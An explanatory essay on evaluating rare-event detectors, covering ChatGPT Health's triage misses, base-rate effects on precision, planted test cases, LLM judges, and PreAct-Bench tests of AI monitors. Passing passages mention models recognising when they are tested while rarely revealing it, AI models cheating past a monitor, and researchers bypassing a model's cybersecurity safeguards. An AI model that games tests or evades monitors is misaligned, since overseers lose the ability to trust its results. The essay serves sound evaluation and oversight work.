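Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test with 60 written scenarios from 21 medical specialties, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians decided how urgent each was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then presented every scenario in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient lacked insurance or transport.

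According to the figures that Yamin, Kelly and colleagues used, ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* about 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians did, and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases by *over-triaging* them into emergency care.

The service did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions but worse when the danger was less obvious. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

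#### Would a lower threshold help?

If ChatGPT Health had sent every patient above a single urgency score to hospital, and the scores for emergencies and for other patients had followed bell curves of equal width, a sensitivity of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would put the two groups' average scores only about 1.2 standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of emergencies would then send about half of all other patients to hospital.

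The real trade-off may be much better than that, because better use of the same evidence might prevent some misses. In the asthma case, the service identified the evidence but failed to act on it. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, which the service reportedly ran on, how harmful a miss was, the model used the evidence better and avoided some misses.

ChatGPT Health's alerts for suicide risk had a different fault. They were supposed to direct users at high risk to a crisis line, but they appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to harm themselves. If an alert appeared in 30% of high-risk cases and 60% of lower-risk ones, for example, its likelihood ratio would be 0.5, so an alert would lower the probability that the user was at high risk. A lower threshold would add alerts for both groups, but they would still be more common in lower-risk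 cases.

#### What the test can and cannot measure

The 960 responses come from only 60 scenarios, each tested in 16 versions, so the sample is smaller than it looks. If the service misjudged one emergency in every version, that scenario alone would add 16 errors. The researchers also chose the mix of cases and included pressures that could mislead the service. The 52% miss rate therefore applies to these scenarios and may differ for real users, who may describe their symptoms more or less clearly. Mount Sinai adds that the test covered one point in time and that updates could change the results.

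A test with a chosen mix of cases also doesn't show how common emergencies are among real users. OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using the tool for health information. If one in 1,000 of them had an emergency and the test's error rates applied to everyone, the service would miss about 20,800 emergencies a day and send about four million other people to hospital unnecessarily. The four million figure is almost certainly far too high, because most everyday health questions are easier than the test scenarios. But a company might still hesitate to make such a service more cautious, because that could send more people to hospital unnecessarily.

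### Which errors reach the people who set thresholds

None of these cases shows that tuning a system to a low base rate caused a miss. Anthropic set its biology threshold very low even though attackers are rare. OpenAI's stated reason for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account was the lack of an imminent plan, not the rarity of attackers. The Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health's answers and didn't examine how OpenAI had tuned it.

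Companies tend to react to the errors they can see. Anthropic's users encountered false alarms in biology every day, and the company narrowed its biology safeguards within two months. A company can change a threshold even faster if someone demonstrates a miss. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It restored access on 1 July. Anthropic said the bypass revealed nothing dangerous, since several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

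The gap in the bioweapon filters for contractors lasted eleven months. The setting that stopped the classifiers from blocking requests also stopped them from recording what they flagged, and the contractors had no blocked questions to complain about.

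## Testing protection when real cases are scarce

If the clinic confirms 25 emergencies in a month instead of the usual 50, fewer patients may be in danger, or the screen may be missing more of them. The clinic can't tell which from its records, because staff rarely learn about emergencies that the screen didn't flag. To find out, the clinic has to choose measures that would show a lapse in protection, then test the screen on cases whose true class staff already know.

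### How averages hide a loss of protection

Suppose one message in 1,000 is an emergency, and a developer raises the message screen's threshold from 2 to 2.67 after staff complain about false alarms.

| Measure | Threshold 2 | Threshold 2.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| Precision | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 25% |

Per 100,000 messages, false alarms fall from 2,273 to 379, while misses rise by only 25. Accuracy averages over all messages, so it improves, and precision almost triples. AUROC doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Of the four measures, only sensitivity shows that the clinic now finds half as many of the people in danger.

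### What each measure hides

Reporting sensitivity separately for the rare class is the simplest remedy, but sensitivity does not measure false alarms. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few known cases. If a screen catches five of ten emergencies, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 19% to 81%.

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of rare cases than real streams do, so precision measured on them needs to be recalculated. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, uses Bayes' rule to do this for a more realistic base rate. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a precision of 90% on a balanced test set, 44% at a base rate of 8% and 0.9% at one in 1,000. Recalculated precision still does not count misses, so a very cautious detector can score well and find almost nothing. The recalculation can also make a small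 test look conclusive. A monitor that catches 70% of rare cases and raises no false alarms on 200 ordinary ones has a calculated precision of 100% at any base rate. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean a precision of 4.5% at a base rate of one in 1,000.

A *precision–recall curve* plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold. It shows what a clinic could achieve by moving the threshold, but not which threshold the clinic is using, so it would be the same for both columns of the table. The curve also depends on the base rate of the test data. At a sensitivity of 50%, the message screen's precision is 96% on balanced data and 2.2% at a base rate of one in 1,000. The area under the curve, a common summary, doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate.

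#### Averaging over base rates

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose a score that takes account of costs, calibration and uncertainty about the base rate:

1. Choose a cost ratio and the lowest and highest plausible base rates.
2. For each base rate in that range, correct the software's probabilities to that rate, apply the cost rule and calculate the benefit of the resulting decisions.
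3. Average the results, giving equal weight to equal steps in the log odds of the base rate.

When the range runs from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight falls on rates below one in 1,000. A single formula gives the average without a separate calculation for each rate.

The table applies the idea to the message screen at three base rates. It gives the weighted total of errors per 100,000 messages, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed case as 1,000. The second version of the software ranks messages in the same order as the first, but the odds it gives are ten times too low.

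| Base rate | Accurate probabilities | Odds ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 71,200 | 173,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31,700 | 57,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,200 | 9,100 |
| Average | 36,700 | 80,000 |

AUROC and the precision–recall curve would be the same for both versions, but the average cost would more than double. Flores and colleagues found a similar conflict in predictions of hospital deaths. AUROC was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the probabilities were badly calibrated for the former and almost perfectly calibrated for the latter. They caution that the sample was too small to support conclusions about the full dataset.

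The average can hide neglect at low base rates. The highest base rate dominates it, because more emergencies mean more harm to prevent. A screen that flagged nothing at one in 10,000 but worked well at the other two rates would raise the average by less than 3%. A clinic worried about such neglect should therefore look at the separate rows too. The framework also assumes that the clinic knows the current base rate when it makes decisions and that the cases within each class keep looking the same.

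### Planted cases

All these measures need known cases from the rare class, which may take a long time to collect. *Look how far we have come*, a review of training for people who read mammograms, notes that screening in rich countries finds only about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women. Audits can take several years to gather enough cases to judge one reader.

A clinic can get an answer sooner by planting test cases. Staff write messages that describe emergencies, send them through the normal system and count how many reach a crisis worker. If sensitivity has fallen from 50% to 25%, about 23 planted messages give an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false warning if nothing has changed. The number needed doesn't depend on how rare real emergencies are. But the clinic must leave planted messages out of its base-rate estimates, or emergencies will seem more common than they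 are.

For years, airports have tested baggage screeners with *threat image projection*. The software adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. In many countries, screeners who miss too many of these images have to retrain.

#### Probe trials in visual search

Planting cases may also counteract people's tendency to miss real ones when they are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by having students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 "probe" trials that always contained a T and showed participants where it was after they had answered. Participants then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare.

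In a second experiment, participants searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the probes. The more often a letter appeared, the more its detection improved. When every probe contained the same letter, detection of the other letter didn't improve.

Eye tracking suggested a reason. When most probes contained an O, for example, people looked first at the Q shapes that resembled it, but they didn't examine more items before giving up. In a final experiment, the probes improved detection of the more frequently planted letter from 70.5% to 78.9%, and they helped even without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a particular target seem more common.

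Letters are much simpler than emergencies, and a 10% base rate is far higher than most screening rates. The experiment also used many probes, which raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% among the clinic's 2,323 flagged messages, of which 50 are emergencies, staff would have to plant about 700 fake emergencies. Reading them would take 35 hours, and workers would need some way to learn quickly that a message was planted, so that they didn't attempt a real rescue.

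### Cutting false alarms in an education product

Planted cases can also show whether reducing false alarms has weakened protection too much. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses language models as judges to look for failures in its products' responses, such as ignoring a student's distress or stating something false. The judges check responses after the fact and send flagged ones to analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that false alarms had overwhelmed the analysts. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of use and failed to confirm 94% of them.

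The team changed 21 judges. It chose the best model for each and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear failures counted. It also ran most judges up to five times on the same response, flagging the response only if every run found a failure. To check that the judges hadn't become too lenient, the team built 570 examples of severe failures. The team rejected one proposed version of the student-safety judge because it passed a response that ignored a student's distress.

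On a separate set of 2,482 difficult test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88 and false alarms fell by 99%. Real failures among the flags rose from 24 to 43, and precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. Every judge caught all of its severe examples, whereas the weakest judge had caught 73% before the changes.

This is good evidence that reducing false alarms needn't increase misses of obvious failures, but much weaker evidence about subtle ones, because the team had removed borderline cases from the severe set. Requiring every run to agree makes subtle failures much more likely to be missed. Five independent runs that each have a 99% chance of catching an obvious failure will all catch it 95% of the time, but if the chance is 80% for a subtler failure, all five will catch it only 33% of the time. Repeated runs of the same model tend to agree, so the real loss is probably smaller, and MagicSchool keeps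 a record of split decisions. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be unsuitable for a system that has to protect users immediately.

The samples were also small, with between 12 and 79 severe examples per judge. A perfect score on 12 examples is compatible with a true sensitivity of 73.5%. The team tuned the judges on the same test cases it used to measure the fall in flags, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.

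### Defects that a judge noticed but did not report

An AI judge can recognise a failure that the testing system never reports. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged simulated conversations with the agent, and a separate pass-or-fail gate decided which ones counted as failures. In one batch, people who read the transcripts identified nine recurring problems, of which the automated system had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate marked none as failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

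The judge's notes often described the problem. Across 220 conversations, they described a suspected bug 125 times, and 114 of these notes concerned the contents of the customer's cart or the confirmation of an order. The scoring form had no category for such faults, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

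A more perceptive judge wouldn't have fixed this problem. A planted defect might have exposed it on the first day, if the testers had checked whether the gate failed the conversation and not just whether the judge mentioned the defect. For the same reason, the clinic should count a planted emergency as caught only when a worker responds to it.

Zhang and colleagues also show that when a gate flags nothing, the confusion-matrix method gives a defect rate of zero or less, however many defects there are. Someone therefore has to examine cases independently to estimate the real rate.

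Human review isn't a perfect standard either. When two people separately read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. If they missed defects independently, this overlap would suggest about 17 conversations with defects, one more than the 16 they found between them. But people tend to miss the same subtle defects, so the true number could be higher. The study covers one product, and its simulated conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so its exact percentages don't carry over to other systems. The defects it measured were also far from rare.

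### Monitoring at an 8% base rate

Every step of a harmful plan can look innocent on its own. *PreAct-Bench* tests whether AI monitors can recognise such plans before anything openly unethical happens. In one example, a professor introduces a grading guide, trains assistants to use it and reserves the right to review final grades. In the next steps, which the monitor doesn't see, the professor uses that review to raise the grades of chosen students.

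The benchmark pairs harmful plans with harmless ones for the same task, so its test data are balanced. On balanced data, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 score of 0.667. Gemma3-4B, a small model, got the same score by flagging almost every plan. GPT-4o scored only 0.613, although it rarely raised a false alarm.

The benchmark's two targets for a practically useful monitor are a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70% at an 8% base rate. None of the seven models in its main comparison met both. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of harmful plans, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31%. Letting a model reason before answering could raise its miss rate. One Qwen3 model missed 27% without reasoning and 52% with it, often because it approved each step separately or accepted procedures that sounded official.

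Despite this result, there are some reasons for optimism. The benchmark reports only one miss rate and one precision per model, although the monitors gave suspicion scores from 0 to 100. A lower score threshold could probably have reduced GPT-5.4's misses while adding some false alarms. GPT-5.4 and two other models also met both targets on academic plans. Newer models may do better.

In another respect, the test is lenient. The benchmark uses the estimated share of user requests that are malicious, 8%, as a stand-in for how often AI agents misbehave. If only one plan in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give Gemma3-27B a precision of 0.6%, and the best Qwen3 model's precision would fall from 89% to about 9%.

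### When planted cases differ from real ones

Planted cases measure sensitivity only to the kinds of case that someone thought to plant. Suppose the clinic's planted messages cover the types that make up 80% of real emergencies. If the screen catches 90% of those types and none of the others, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure is 72%. Repeatedly tuning the screen on the planted messages could widen the gap. The students who became better at finding one letter but not the other show that people can develop the same blind spot.

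Planted cases can also look artificial. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 planted images. About 34% contained visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with bags. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of planted threats on average. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones.

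AI systems may respond to similar clues. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but revealed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but its good results are harder to trust. Tests of simple software can have the same problem if the planted messages share a template that real ones don't.

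Tests with known cases can still be informative. In the UK, mammogram readers regularly take a test of 60 scans in which cancer is far more common than in their normal work. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, say that the results accurately reflect real performance. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared 447 readers and found that those with high cancer detection in real screening scored higher on the test than those who did poorly on both detection and unnecessary recalls. This supports using such tests to find weak readers, but it doesn't show that someone who catches 90% of cancers in a test also catches 90% at work.

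The clinic can make its planted messages more realistic by basing them on emergencies the screen once missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly used examples of cheating that people had found to estimate how often an AI monitor missed cheating by other models. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

### Random audits of unflagged cases

Random checks of unflagged messages can reveal kinds of emergency that nobody thought to plant. They use real messages, so the screen can't treat them differently. But they take a lot of time, as the table shows for the message screen with a threshold of 2, assuming three minutes per message.

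| Base rate | Unflagged messages per missed emergency | Hours of reading to find one, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,950 | 98 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19,500 | 980 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 195,000 | 9,800 |

Detecting a change in sensitivity is even harder. At one emergency per 1,000 messages, reviewers would have to read about 63,000 unflagged messages to detect a fall from 50% to 25% as reliably as they could with 23 planted messages. That would take more than 3,100 hours. MagicSchool stopped including random samples of real responses in its test set because they contained too few true failures to affect the results. It now relies on user reports to reveal new kinds of failure, which works only if users notice them.

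A second AI model can reduce the time staff spend reading by checking every unflagged message and passing on those most likely to be emergencies. Suppose it selects 1% of them and catches 60% of the missed emergencies. Staff would then find 30 of the 50 missed emergencies per 100,000 messages in about 49 hours, compared with more than 2,900 hours if they read messages at random. But the second model may miss the same kinds of emergencies as the first, so it can't replace the random sample.

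A small audit is still worthwhile if the clinic measures sensitivity with planted cases and uses the audit to find out what to plant. At one emergency per 1,000 messages, reading 400 unflagged messages a month takes 20 hours and finds two or three missed emergencies a year, and the clinic can model new planted messages on each one. Some types of missed emergency will still go unnoticed for a long time. If the screen always misses a type that makes up a tenth of emergencies, a year of these audits has only about a 39% chance of finding an example.
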